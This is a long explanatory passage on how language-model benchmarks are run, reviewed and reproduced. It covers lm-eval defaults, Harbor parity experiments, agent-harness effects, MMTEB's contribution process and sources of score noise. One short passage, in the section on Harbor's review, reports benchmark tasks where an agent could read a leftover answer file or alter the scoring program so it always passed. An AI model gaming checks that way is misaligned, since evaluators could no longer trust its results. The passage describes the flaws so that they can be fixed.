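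At the start of December 2026, PyPI, the public index of Python packages, listed version 2.27.33, but much existing software had not moved to the new interface. In October, the download tracker Pepy reported that the older 1.36.8 was still the most downloaded version, with 24.5% of the previous quarter's total. That figure includes automated downloads, so it does not show how many people use the old version.

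### What if a service hides its probabilities?

lm-eval's probability method works only if the framework can see the probabilities. Many commercial services don't provide them, according to Biderman and colleagues. Evaluators then have to ask the model to write its answer, or rely on the scores that its developer has published.

If the model writes its answer, the framework has to find the chosen option in the text, and it may mark a correct answer wrong because the form is unexpected. Some evaluators reduce this problem by restricting the model's output to a fixed format, if the service allows it.

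The two methods can also give different results for the same questions, so comparing a downloadable model tested by probabilities with a commercial model tested by written answers would be misleading. Evaluators can use written answers for both, but this puts some older models at a disadvantage because they have not learned to follow formatting instructions.

Running a large benchmark through a paid service is expensive, and Biderman and colleagues point out that this cost falls most heavily on independent researchers, whose results would be the most credible. Relying on scores reported by developers is cheaper, but developers want their models to look good.

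### Strong defaults that users can change

An interface with many settings can be as confusing as one with too few. In lm-eval, every task comes with a recommended set-up, and users can change any part of it. For example, they can change the prompt with one line in a configuration file.

Good defaults matter because most users don't know each benchmark's peculiarities. Almost all the questions in ARC, a science test, have four possible answers, but one has five. MMLU's official score is the average over all questions, and averaging the scores of its 57 subjects instead can change the result by several points. lm-eval also reports a standard error with each score by default.

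When researchers disagree about how to run a task, Biderman and colleagues choose the default in this order:

1. the procedure that people who train language models widely agree on;
2. a clear official implementation;
3. the procedure that people who evaluate language models widely agree on;
4. the lm-eval team's preferred choice among the common procedures, with priority for those in papers by model trainers.

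Surprisingly, the lm-eval team puts model trainers ahead of the benchmark's own creators, and it gives four reasons. Trainers are harder to persuade to change their practices than evaluators are. Many don't release their models in the form they tested, so other researchers have to copy their method to make a comparison. They also tend to be the first to learn how best to test new models. Finally, they are influential enough that many users will follow them anyway.

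Only the third reason suggests that the trainers' method is probably better. The others concern making scores comparable, which is a legitimate but separate aim. The same paper warns that developers face pressure to choose prompts that make their models look good. Requiring wide agreement gives some protection against this, since rival companies are unlikely to adopt a method that favours only one of them. But they could all adopt a method that makes every model look better.

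### Does an adapted benchmark still give the same score?

Harbor's adapters are another source of error, because small changes to the prompt, the tools or the scoring program can move a score by several points. Shi and colleagues therefore run parity experiments, which test the same model and agent on both the original and the adapted benchmark.

The developers normally run each version three times and calculate the mean score and its standard error, s/√k, where s is the standard deviation of the scores and k is the number of runs. An adapter passes if the standard errors can explain the difference between the two means. If it fails, the developers look for the fault and repeat the experiment.

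| Benchmark | Tasks in the experiment | Original score (%) | Harbor score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 of 731 | 35.7 ± 0.6 | 36.3 ± 1.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 499 of 500 | 56.3 ± 0.0 | 54.5 ± 0.7 |
| FrontierCS | 10 of 172 | 68.9 ± 11.5 | 53.4 ± 9.9 |
| GAIA2 | 100 of 800 | 6.0 ± 1.0 | 6.0 ± 0.0 |
| SWE-smith | 100 of 100 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The SWE-Bench Pro result is good evidence that the adapter works, at least for the agent and model in the experiment. The FrontierCS result is much weaker evidence. The scores differ by 15.5 points, but the standard error of the difference is √(11.5² + 9.9²), or about 15.2 points, so the experiment could not have detected even a large fault. On SWE-bench Verified, a gap of only 1.8 points is about 2.6 times its standard error. A better rule would set the largest acceptable difference in advance and require enough runs to rule out anything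 larger.

Agreement can also be uninformative when the model is too weak. The SWE-smith experiment used Claude 3 Haiku, an old model that solved no tasks in either version. An adapter that made every task impossible would have given the same result.

The GAIA2 adapter passed its parity experiment with identical means but had a serious fault. GAIA2's tasks take place in simulated apps, where events happen while the agent works. Human reviewers later examined four of the tasks and found that the adapter never triggered the events that the tests were waiting for, so every attempt ran out of time. The parity experiment had used GAIA2's own agent, but most other agents connect to the simulation differently. Designers should therefore also run a parity experiment with a capable model and the type of agent that most users will choose.

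Many benchmarks originally sent questions directly to a language model, without an agent. For these, Shi and colleagues added an agent to a copy of the original and compared that copy with the Harbor version. This comparison is a sensible check of the translation, but it doesn't show that Harbor's scores match those from the original method. On Reasoning Gym, a collection of generated puzzles, agents that could write code did substantially better than models that answered directly.

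### One agent harness for all, or each company's own?

Even with a shared task format, benchmark designers must choose which agent harness runs each model. Using the same harness for every model seems fairer because they all get the same tools. But customers usually use a model through its company's own product, and the company may have trained the model to work with that product. Shi and colleagues tested both options. Their neutral harness, Terminus-2, lets a model act only through text commands. It also has no built-in step for checking and correcting work, whereas Claude Code and Codex let the model keep revising.

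The choice of agent can determine what a benchmark measures. SimpleQA tests factual recall, but its Harbor version allows internet access. GPT-5-nano scored 15.8% with Terminus-2 and 76.2% with Codex, probably because Terminus-2 has no built-in web search. The Codex result therefore mostly reflects the ability to look up facts rather than recall them.

On ResearchCodeBench, GPT-5.4 scored 0.6% with the Terminus-2 harness and 86.6% with Codex. The other GPT and Gemini models also scored below 1% with Terminus-2, but between 42% and 83% with their own companies' harnesses. Because models of such different ability all scored close to zero with Terminus-2, the likely cause is a mismatch between the benchmark and the harness. That mismatch probably explains much of why ResearchCodeBench scores were so hard to predict from other benchmarks.

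A company's own harness isn't always better. On SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, GPT-5.4 rose from 46.9% with Terminus-2 to 58.2% with Codex, but GPT-5-nano fell from 21.7% to 0.4%. The harness can also reverse the order of models. With Terminus-2, GPT-5.4 scored 35.6% on MMMLU, well behind GPT-5-nano's 58.2%. With Codex, it led by 83.8% to 60.2%. (Time limits can change these gaps too.)

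### How much does the agent harness matter overall?

To estimate the average effects, Shi and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all the scores:

score = baseline + model effect + harness effect + benchmark effect + error.

The benchmark effect accounts for some benchmarks being harder than others. On a scale from 0 to 1, the estimated model effects ranged from −0.216 for GPT-5-nano to 0.235 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The harness effects ranged from −0.042 for Terminus-2 to 0.045 for Codex, so the range for models was 5.2 times as wide. The researchers concluded that the choice of model matters more than the choice of harness.

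That is true for this sample, but the ratio depends heavily on the weakest model. Without GPT-5-nano's estimate, the span for models falls to 0.237, about 2.7 times the span for harnesses. Among the best models from the three companies, it is 0.106, or 1.2 times the harness span. Someone choosing between leading models should therefore consider the harness nearly as carefully as the model.

Adding up the estimated effects gives the following average scores for those three models.

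| Model | With Terminus-2 | With its company's own harness |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.5% | 67.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 60.9% | 65.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.9% | 64.6% |

The best and worst of the three are 10.6 points apart with Terminus-2, but only 2.4 points apart with their own companies' software. The neutral harness keeps the tools the same, but it lowers the scores of OpenAI's models much more than those of Google's.

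These averages are approximate because the formula assumes that a harness helps or harms every model equally, and the SciCode results show that it doesn't. Measuring such differences would require estimating a separate effect for each combination of model and harness.

Designers also can't always use each company's own harness. In the Harbor-Index evaluation, Shi and colleagues ran six models from other companies in both Anthropic's Claude Code and Terminus-2. Three did better with Terminus-2, one did better with Claude Code, and two did equally well with both. The differences were only one or two tasks out of 82, so they don't show which harness suits these models better. For models like these, a designer should name the harness beside the score and not describe it as the model's own harness.

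## How do outside contributors add tasks, and who checks them?

A shared format lets people outside the core team write a task once and know that it will run on every supported model. The maintainers then have to decide which tasks to accept and how closely to check them.

### From a dataset to a merged task

MTEB's code is on GitHub, a site where developers store and discuss software. Outside contributors edit their own copy of the code, because they can't change the official one directly. They then open a pull request, which shows exactly what would change, to ask the maintainers to merge their edits into the official copy. Anyone can comment on the request, and the contributor can revise the work until a maintainer merges or rejects it.

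The GitHub user michaeldinzinger (2025) proposed WebFAQ, a dataset of question-and-answer pairs from websites' FAQ pages, in a pull request titled *fix*. The contributor argued that MTEB had nothing similar. Kenneth Enevoldsen, one of the maintainers, merged the pull request on 7 March 2025, by which time it contained four sets of changes.

A contributor now goes through roughly these steps, most of which come from the instructions in MTEB's *Adding a dataset*:

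1. Upload the data to Hugging Face.
2. Write a file that names the data and says which task type it belongs to. The file inherits the loading and scoring code for that type.
3. Describe the task, including its languages and main metric.
4. Calculate statistics about the data, which can reveal duplicates, very short texts or too few examples.
5. Run some small models on the task and report their scores.
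6. Open the pull request.

A form in the pull request, MTEB's checklist for new datasets, also asks why the dataset is worth adding.

For MMTEB, the description in step 3 had 19 fields. Contributors had to state the licence, when the data was collected, who labelled it, and whether the text was original, human-translated, machine-translated or written by a language model. These details take time to find, but the maintainers needed them later to choose tasks for the main multilingual benchmark.

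Opening the pull request starts the automatic checks. According to Chung and colleagues, software verifies the format, looks for missing or invalid fields and confirms that the data is available on Hugging Face. It also tests the package on Windows and Linux, using tasks of two or three examples and, to save time, fake models that return random vectors. These tests can detect a new file that would break the package, but not wrong labels, so a person still has to review the task.

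Merging a task makes it available to anyone who uses the package. The task affects a leaderboard's ranking only if someone also adds it to a named benchmark, and MTEB has a separate guide for doing so.

### Adding a new type of task

A dataset that doesn't fit any existing task type needs new loading and scoring code. One example is multi-label classification, where a text can have several labels, such as a news story about both sport and finance. Before MMTEB, contributors had to leave such datasets out or reduce them to one label per text.

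To add this type, Enevoldsen and colleagues had to decide how to turn vectors into sets of labels. Their code draws ten training samples, each with eight examples of every label, and trains a classifier on each sample. The classifier labels a new text based on the training texts with the most similar vectors. They also had to choose a metric. If the correct labels are "sport" and "finance", a prediction of only "sport" might get no credit under one metric and some credit under another.

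A mistake in a dataset affects one task, but a mistake in the scoring code affects every task of that type, so new task types deserve much closer review. Maintainers can also reduce the amount of code to check by merging similar types. For example, Hugging Face explains that retrieval and reranking use the same base code in version 2 of the package. The main difference is that a reranking dataset also includes the short list of documents for the model to rank.

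### How MMTEB recruited and credited people

Enevoldsen and colleagues sought contributors from universities, companies and communities that speak less widely used languages. They coordinated the work publicly on GitHub and offered co-authorship of the paper to anyone who earned ten points.

| Contribution | Points |
|---|---|
| Adding a dataset | 2, plus 4 for each new language |
| Adding a task type | 2, plus the points for its dataset |
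| Reviewing a pull request | 2 for each reviewer |
| Completing the description of an existing dataset | 1 |
| Running a model on all relevant tasks | Usually 1 |
| Fixing or improving the code | Usually 2 to 10 |

A contributor could earn co-authorship by adding one dataset with two new languages, whereas a reviewer had to check five pull requests. People therefore had a stronger reason to add languages, which was the project's main aim, than to check other people's work. The organisers acknowledged that the points did not always match the effort. A dataset that was ready to use earned the same as one that needed extensive reformatting and several rounds of review. A review could take a few minutes or involve a long discussion of the data and code.

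A few years earlier, BIG-bench had also taken submissions as pull requests and offered co-authorship for accepted tasks. By 2022 it had 204 tasks from about 450 authors. Most contributors supplied a file of examples in a standard format, but those whose tasks needed a program could write one. MMTEB used points to extend this kind of credit to people who reviewed tasks, fixed code or ran models.

### What a quick test with two models can catch

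At least one of MMTEB's main contributors reviewed every new task. Contributors also had to run two small multilingual models on it, and the reviewers looked more closely if:

- either score was within two percentage points of random guessing, which can mean that the labels are in the wrong order;
- a score was nearly perfect, which can mean that the task is trivial or that the text gives away the answer;
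- both models scored about the same, which can mean that the task doesn't separate good models from bad ones.

For example, random guessing on a task with four equally common labels gives 25%, so reviewers would look more closely at a task with a score of 26%. They searched for errors in the code or data and, where possible, consulted someone who knew the language. They could still accept the task if they decided it was simply difficult.

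This check can find serious faults with little effort, and it makes sense to treat an odd score as a reason to investigate a task rather than reject it. The check would miss many smaller problems, though. If one label in ten were wrong, both models would probably still get believable scores, and the better model would still score higher.

### How Harbor reviews a whole benchmark

A pull request to Harbor usually adds an entire benchmark, so there is much more to check. The contributor first translates the tasks, rebuilds their computing environments and runs the benchmark's own reference solutions, which should all pass. The last step is a parity experiment. Shi and colleagues also wrote a guide that lets contributors use coding agents for some of this work.

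The review has three stages:

1. A bot checks the code's style and format, the documentation, and whether the reference solutions pass.
2. One to three people from a trained team of five check that the tasks still mean the same thing, that the environments work and that the parity results are sound.
3. The team lead approves any important design decisions, such as which tasks to use in the parity experiment.

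The process generated more than 10,000 GitHub comments for over 80 benchmarks, or about 100 each. Some of the comments may come from bots, so the total is only a rough guide to how much work people did.

Running the reference solutions is useful because many benchmarks contain tasks that nobody could pass. In SWE-Bench Pro, for example, 15 of the 731 reference solutions were invalid and another nine ran out of time. But a passing reference solution shows only that the tests accept at least one answer, and they could still reject every other correct one.

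It also can't show that the tests reject wrong answers. Shi and colleagues found tasks where an agent could look up the answer in the public dataset, read an answer file left in its workspace, or change the scoring program so that it always reported a pass. Reviewers now make contributors fix such flaws before merging, for example by restricting internet access or running the scoring program separately.

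### A large pool and a smaller benchmark

Projects can accept many tasks without using them all to rank models. In MMTEB, the full collection is an open pool, and each benchmark is a list of tasks chosen from it. The table shows how many tasks remained at each stage for three of these benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Relevant tasks in the pool | After removing unsuitable tasks | Final benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
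| Multilingual | 550 | 343 | 132 |
| European languages | 420 | 228 | 74 |
| Indian languages | 55 | 44 | 23 |

(The paper also gives the multilingual total as 131.)

The pool can have a fairly low entry standard because a mediocre task does little harm there. A researcher who works on Danish news can still use a dataset that is too specialised for the main ranking. The maintainers can spend their limited time on the tasks that affect the leaderboard, and they don't have to change a published ranking each time someone adds a dataset. BIG-bench did something similar with BIG-bench Lite, a selection of 24 tasks, and Harbor-Index is a much smaller selection from Harbor's pool.

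Selecting a main benchmark from a larger pool of contributed tasks has two drawbacks. People may assume that every task in the pool was checked as carefully as those in the main benchmark. The benchmark is also limited to tasks that people contributed. MMTEB's pool had 55 tasks for Indian languages, compared with 420 for European ones. Of the 23 tasks in the final Indian benchmark, 13 test classification and only two test retrieval, so it is a poor guide for someone building a search engine in Tamil or Bengali.

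### How a broken task passes for a hard one

Many broken tasks can pass an initial AI audit. For Harbor-Index, fourteen reviewers examined difficult tasks that had already passed one. They checked whether the tests matched the instruction and whether the difficulty came from the problem itself rather than from details such as unstated formatting rules. Across more than 30 benchmarks, they rejected about a third of the hardest candidates as broken.

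A broken task can look like a hard one because most models fail both, so selecting for difficulty raises the share of broken tasks. Suppose that in a pool of 1,000 tasks, 50 are impossible because of a mistake, 100 are sound but so hard that models rarely solve them, and 850 are easier. Keeping only the low-scoring tasks leaves 150, of which a third are broken, compared with 5% of the whole pool. Harbor's figure therefore doesn't mean that a third of all benchmark tasks are faulty.

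The reviewers found several kinds of fault:

- **GAIA2:** All four of the tasks that reached them were impossible because Harbor's adapter never triggered the simulated events. The final Harbor-Index includes five GAIA2 tasks, so users should check that the events occur in the version they run.
- **SWE-bench Pro:** As well as unstated wording in log messages, the tests for one task looked for hidden labels on parts of a web page that the instruction never mentioned.
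- **CRustBench:** Agents translate programs from C into Rust, a language designed to prevent memory errors. The tests accepted only one hand-written set of function definitions, so they rejected safe, working translations that defined the functions differently. Requiring a particular interface can be fair, but only if the agent knows what it is.

The reviewers' instructions included further examples of tasks to reject. In one, from the database benchmark Spider 2, the official answer came from a faulty formula for the distance between two places, so an agent that used the correct formula would fail the tests.

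Such faults can also distort the ranking of models. If a test requires a log message that the task doesn't specify, a model that happens to use the expected wording will beat one that writes better code. A model that has seen the official solution in training has an even greater advantage.

### How reliable is the figure of one third?

The figure depends on the reviewers' judgement, and people can disagree about whether a test is unfair. Shi and colleagues did not report how often their reviewers agreed. In a separate part of the study, people labelled why agents failed in 182 attempts. They blamed a mismatch between the instruction and the tests in 16 attempts in one round and 34 in another. Agreement between the rounds was only 0.32 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers considered the category too unreliable and dropped it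 from their analysis.

Unlike in that exercise, people reviewing the tasks could discuss difficult cases, so their level of disagreement may have been different. Still, the exercise suggests that another team could have arrived at a noticeably different percentage. Clear faults, such as the GAIA2 events that never happened, are better evidence than the overall percentage.

The percentage also leaves out the hard tasks that the AI auditor, Gemini 3 Flash, had removed. To test the auditor, the researchers had a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7, review 74 tasks. The two models agreed on 69 of them. In most of the other five cases, Opus accepted the task and Gemini rejected it. Gemini never accepted a task that Opus rejected.

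A strict auditor suits Harbor-Index, which needed only about a hundred tasks from a pool of thousands and could lose some good ones and still have enough. It would be more harmful in a project like MMTEB, where a wrongly rejected dataset might be the only one in its language.

### Who does the reviewing?

Many people contribute, but a few do much of the checking. MMTEB's published table of points lists 25 people who reviewed pull requests. Three of them earned 664 of the 860 points for reviewing, or 77%. Each review earned two points, so the busiest reviewer, Enevoldsen, reviewed about 163 pull requests. The project would have struggled if one or two of these three had left.

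Automatic checks save reviewers from reading badly formatted submissions, but someone still has to answer questions about each accepted task, fix it when the data moves and keep the instructions up to date. MTEB's documentation grew from a single page into a set of linked files, which Chung and colleagues said had become more likely to disagree with the code. They planned to generate the documentation from the code. A separate team at Harbor regularly updates old adapters, the contributor guide and the bot's instructions together, so that newcomers don't follow rules that reviewers have abandoned.

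Unclear licences are another burden. A volunteer may easily download a dataset but be unable to find out who may copy or share it. MMTEB's maintainers kept such datasets out of the main multilingual benchmark, so some of the work of adding them did not help to rank models.

Contributors also tend to add what they know or need. English has 290 tasks in MMTEB, more than any other language. Smaller languages appear mostly in classification and translation-matching tasks, for which data is easier to find. Chung and colleagues noted that MTEB still had limited coverage of the arts, culture and health.

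### What did MTEB gain from being open?

Outside contributors helped MMTEB most by adding languages that a small team would probably have missed. The original MTEB got most of its language coverage from translated data or from tasks that match sentences with their translations, whereas MMTEB covers more than 250 languages even without the matching tasks. MMTEB had more than 170 contributors, and some of them made new datasets instead of adapting existing ones.

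For example, they built a clustering task from Wikipedia in 14 languages, including Manx, Maltese, Ilokano and Walloon. They took the first paragraph of each article and used Wikipedia's topic categories as the correct groups. They left out articles with more than one main topic because these would have no single correct group. Nobody had to label the articles by hand, and others can use the same method for any language whose Wikipedia has these categories.

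When a language model writes the test, it is harder to do without another team member's knowledge. For a set of search tasks in 16 languages, contributors had GPT-4o write questions from Wikipedia paragraphs that contain the answers. They compared this approach with a set of human-written German questions, and the two ranked models similarly, with a correlation of 0.93. But the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.69 to 1, and GPT-4o performs well in German, so the result is weak evidence that its Bengali questions sound like something a person would type into a search engine.

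Speakers of the language could check this, and openness made them easier to find. MMTEB's organisers consulted them where possible, but their point system gave four points for adding a new language and only two for reviewing a task in it. Giving a speaker's careful review as much credit as the dataset itself would have put more effort where automatic checks are weakest.

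## What must be recorded and fixed for a score to be reproduced?

People mean different things when they say that a score is reproducible, and each meaning requires different information:

- Exact repetition: someone repeats the run with the same set-up and gets the same number.
- Independent rerun: another team follows the published method and gets a number within the stated margin of error.
- Agreement in conclusions: a team with different software reaches the same conclusion, for example about which of two models is better.

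Komninos's two published scores on Banking77 differ by about nine test questions, so the score was not reproduced exactly. Both scores still put Komninos ahead of BERT.

Reproducing a score exactly is not evidence that it is right, because a program with a bug can produce the same wrong number every time. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026), a paper on numerical differences between machines, makes the same point about models: "a repeatable but wrong model remains wrong".

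### Why a benchmark's name is not enough

In 2023, researchers at Hugging Face compared three implementations of MMLU: the original code, HELM's version and lm-eval's. According to Biderman and colleagues, both the scores and the order of the models differed widely. LLaMA 65B has published MMLU scores of both 63.7 and 48.8, a gap that *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) attributes to differences between evaluation frameworks.

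The prompt alone can have an even larger effect. Biderman and colleagues ran five models on ARC Challenge, the harder part of the ARC science test, with two common prompt styles. A cloze prompt gives only the question, and the framework checks which answer the model gives the highest probability as a continuation. An MMLU-style prompt also lists the possible answers with letters, and the model chooses a letter.

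| Model | Cloze prompt | MMLU-style prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 38.0% | 26.6% |
| Falcon-7B | 40.2% | 25.9% |
| Llama-2-7B | 43.5% | 42.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 50.1% | 72.4% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 56.7% | 81.3% |

The margins of error were all below three points. Mixtral came first with both prompts, but its lead over GPT-NeoX was 19 points with one and 55 with the other. Falcon was close to Llama with the cloze prompt and 17 points behind with the MMLU-style one.

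GPT-NeoX's lower score is about what random guessing would give. The researchers read its output and found that the model was not following the format. On ARC's easier questions, its score fell from 72.4% to 26.5%. Someone who saw only the MMLU-style results could have concluded that the model knew almost no science.

Developers don't always say which prompt they used. Biderman and colleagues could match the published ARC scores of Mixtral and the largest Llama 2 model only with the MMLU-style prompt. They inferred that the developers had used it, but found no mention of it in the technical reports.

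Even the name of a metric can be ambiguous. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text, and lower is better. If L is the model's total prediction error on the text, perplexity is e^(L/N), where N is the text's length, which some programs count in tokens and others in words. Batzner and colleagues give Llama-2-7B's perplexity on the same text as 5.47 by tokens and 8.79 by words. Researchers often use perplexity to check whether compressing a model has damaged it. Comparing a token-based score from before compression with a word-based score from after it would appear to show serious damage even if nothing had changed.

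### How MTEB identifies what produced a score

Chung and colleagues describe four levels of versioning in MTEB.

| Level | What the version identifies | When it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The procedure for running and scoring | The maintainers change the method, for example how they sample the data |
| Dataset | One exact revision of the data, usually on Hugging Face | Someone corrects wrong labels or removes duplicates |
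| Model | A particular set of weights, or a version of a commercial service | The developer releases an update |
| Code | The release of the mteb package | The maintainers publish new software |

A score's record must give separate versions for the task and the dataset, because a task can change while its data stay the same. For example, MTEB's faster clustering tasks use a small sample of the same documents, so the dataset version alone would not show which method produced the score.

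Users are supposed to be able to tell from the code's version number whether a new release is compatible with an old one. Because the maintainers sometimes broke this rule, a record needs the full number, such as 1.36.8, not just "version 1".

MTEB also fixes its random seeds. A seed is a number that determines a program's random choices, such as where a clustering algorithm starts or which examples a classifier learns from. Fixing the seed helps make a score exactly repeatable, but it can also hide how much the score depends on those choices. A designer should therefore try several seeds before release and publish the spread of scores.

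Developers submit scores through pull requests to a public results repository, which the leaderboard reads. Each submission needs a working implementation of the model and records the versions of the package, dataset and model. Maintainers and other users can check the method and question unusual results. A reviewer who doesn't rerun the model could still miss an error if the score is believable.

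### What a complete record looks like

The record below is for an invented model on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. It combines MTEB's four levels with details that matter for language models.

| Field | Example | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester and date | A university group with no link to the developer, 12 October 2026 | Developers have a reason to prefer flattering settings |
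| Model | Example-7B, revision 4c1e9a2 | Several models can share a name |
| Inference software | vLLM 0.11.0, run locally | Different software can give different output from the same weights |
| Hardware | Two A100 GPUs, batch size 16 | Both affect rounding |
| Number format | BF16 | Less precise formats cause larger rounding errors |
| Dataset | MATH500, revision 9f0b7d3 | The problems or answers may later change |
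| Task version | 2 | The method may later change |
| Evaluation framework | lm-eval 0.4.9, with the configuration file and a list of installed packages | Other packages can change how the data load |
| Prompt | The full text, with no worked examples | It can change scores by more than 20 points |
| Sampling | Temperature 0.7, top-p 0.95, at most 32,768 tokens, seeds 1 to 5 | These settings affect what the model writes |
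| Answer extraction | The last expression in a box | A different rule may miss correct answers |
| Grader | A program that compares formulas, version 1.3 | Graders can disagree |
| Metric | Share of correct answers, higher is better | Similar names can refer to different calculations |
| Coverage | All 500 problems, five attempts each, no failed runs | Leaving out problems can change the score |
| Score | 82.4% (2,060 of 2,500 answers) | |
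| Uncertainty | Standard error of 1.5 points; standard deviation of 0.9 points between runs | A rerun needs a margin to be judged against |
| Individual answers | A file with 2,500 rows and a checksum | Anyone can score the answers again |

The file of individual answers is especially useful because it lets other people check the scoring without paying to run the model, even if the model is no longer available. lm-eval can save these answers automatically.

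### A common format for results

Each framework saves its results in its own format, so comparing results across frameworks can take weeks. Batzner and colleagues designed a shared format and wrote programs that convert results from HELM, lm-eval and Inspect AI, the UK AI Security Institute's framework. Other contributors wrote converters for public leaderboards. Each run has one file that records the source, model, settings and scores, and an optional second file that contains the individual answers.

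By May 2026, the public collection had more than 200,000 results from 2,273 benchmarks. The project accepts incomplete records because otherwise it would have to exclude most existing results. If the temperature is unknown, for example, the project leaves it out of the record rather than assuming a default. The project also keeps conflicting scores, such as LLaMA 65B's two MMLU results. Both can be valid records, and a reader can see that they came from different frameworks.

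More than 98% of the collection's results don't identify the company or platform that ran the model. That figure overstates the problem among evaluation frameworks, since 71% of the results came from alphaXiv alone. But even with each of the 31 source formats weighted equally, only 27% of results identified the platform and 23% gave the temperature.

Batzner and colleagues also used the format to check old results. They ran three models on 14 HELM tests and compared each answer's score with the official one. On WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, about 92% of the scores agreed, which is consistent with random sampling. On one reasoning test, the official records for the model Pythia contained only empty answers, which had scored zero. The new run produced real answers and a low score, so the original run seems to have been faulty.

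Scores on a test of matching product listings could not be compared because the old and new runs had used the same HELM instructions but different examples. A change in the data-processing software had altered the order of the rows. Specifying the dataset revision would not have prevented this, but a list of the exact examples would have shown the problem immediately.

A shared format makes such discrepancies easier to find, but their cause may remain unknown if the original record omits how the model was run.

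### Random sampling and rounding

Even a complete record does not guarantee the same output. A language model gives a probability to each possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random. The temperature setting controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of 0, the software always picks the most probable token, so the output should be the same every time. But Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that commercial services still give varying answers at this setting.

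One reason is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result. BF16, a common 16-bit format, can represent 1 and 1.0078 but nothing in between. If a program adds 0.0016 and 0.0027 first, it gets 0.0043, and adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. If it starts with 1 and adds the two small numbers one at a time, each total rounds down to 1.

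The order of additions can depend on the type and number of GPUs and on the batch size, which is how many requests the computer processes together. On a commercial service, the batch size changes with the number of other customers. Thinking Machines Lab, quoted by Simon Willison, concluded that these changes in batch size are the main reason such services give varying answers.

These errors are tiny, but they matter when two tokens are almost equally likely. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model assigned probabilities of 49.75% to "know" and 43.91% to "have" on one set-up, but 46.64% and 46.65% on another. The model then continued from a different word, so the rest of its answer could also differ.

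Yuan and colleagues tested four models at a temperature of 0 on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with only 30 problems, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 set-ups, or less than three problems. On MATH500, the same model's standard deviation was 1.04 points. The set-up therefore does affect scores, but the variation is as large as it was on AIME only when the test is very small.

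With FP32, a 32-bit format, the variation on AIME practically disappeared, and on MATH500 it was at most 0.23 points. FP32 needs more memory, so the researchers also wrote software that stores the model in 16 bits but calculates in 32. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* describes a fix with less overhead, which adds less than 4% to the running time in its tests but reduces the differences without eliminating them.

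Chung and colleagues wrote that rerunning the same versions of MTEB, a dataset and a model would give "identical results across different machines". Nobody can guarantee this because of rounding, but it should be nearly true for embedding models because they don't write an answer one token at a time. A small rounding error moves the vector slightly and affects a search score only if two documents are almost tied.

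### How much do agents vary from run to run?

Agent runs have more opportunities to diverge because each action affects what the agent sees next. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three models with two agent harnesses and two temperature settings on SWE-bench Verified, running each of the 12 combinations ten times. Within each combination, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, even though the set-up was unchanged.

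Setting the temperature to 0 did not make scores reproducible. Qwen3-32B still scored anywhere from 19.8% to 25.2% with the same harness. The setting also reduced the share of tasks DeepSWE-preview solved from 31.4% at its recommended temperature to 20.4%, so a tester who chose 0 for reproducibility would have measured a weaker system than the one people use.

These models were fairly weak by current standards, and stronger ones may be more consistent. But even the best of the three, Devstral-2, had a range of 3.2 points at its recommended temperature with the simpler harness, which would be enough to change the order of close competitors.

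Scores on single tasks vary much more between runs than total scores do. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 and 0.10 on two attempts at the same task. *AgentLens* (2026) reports five runs of GLM-5.1 on a coding benchmark, with an average score of 67.28 and a standard deviation of only 0.94, but on 16 of the 32 test cases, the agent passed in some runs and failed in others.

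Two measures describe this unreliability. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. Suppose an agent solves a task in five of ten attempts. For two of those attempts picked at random, the chance that both succeeded is 10/45, or 22%, and the chance that at least one did is 35/45, or 78%. With its own training harness, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt. With five attempts, it solved 52.9% at least once but only 15.5% every time. Pass@k is relevant to a programmer who can test several solutions and keep the best, while pass^k is relevant to a company that plans to let the agent work without supervision.

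### Variation over runs and variation over questions

Repeating a test shows how much a model's answers vary on the same questions. It does not show how the model would do on different questions of the same kind. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls these prediction noise and data noise, and combines them as follows:

total variance = data variance + prediction variance.

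Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions. A model has a 90% chance of answering each of the 50 easy ones and a 10% chance on each of the 50 hard ones, so its expected score is 50%. The variance for a single randomly chosen question is 0.25, of which 0.16 comes from the difference between easy and hard questions and 0.09 from luck in answering them. Dividing by 100 and taking the square root gives the standard errors:

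- 3 points from prediction noise, for a rerun on the same questions;
- 4 points from data noise, for the choice of questions;
- 5 points in total, for a single run on new questions.

Averaging ten runs would cut the prediction noise from 3 points to about 0.9, but the data noise would still be 4. More runs therefore can't make up for too few questions.

The margin of error should cover only prediction noise when someone independently reruns the same questions, but it should also cover variation from the choice of questions when the score supports a claim about a model's mathematical ability. According to Biderman and colleagues, lm-eval's default standard error estimates how much a score would change with new questions, so it doesn't directly measure how much the score would change if someone reran the same test.

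Comparing two models on the same questions removes some of the data noise. Wang calculated how large the gap between two typical models must be to be statistically significant on HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions. If a researcher runs each model once and ignores which questions each got right, the gap must be about 11 points. If the researcher compares the models question by question and averages their answers over many runs, 2 to 4 points is enough. Question-by-question comparison requires more than the two total scores, which is another reason to publish individual answers.

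Running each agent a few times can greatly reduce the margin of error when comparing scores. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, which is typical of the SWE-bench results, the 95% margin of error for the gap between two agents is about 4.2 points after one run each and 1.9 points after five. A 2-point improvement in a single run is therefore weak evidence of progress, even on the same tasks.

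### Models and graders that change or disappear

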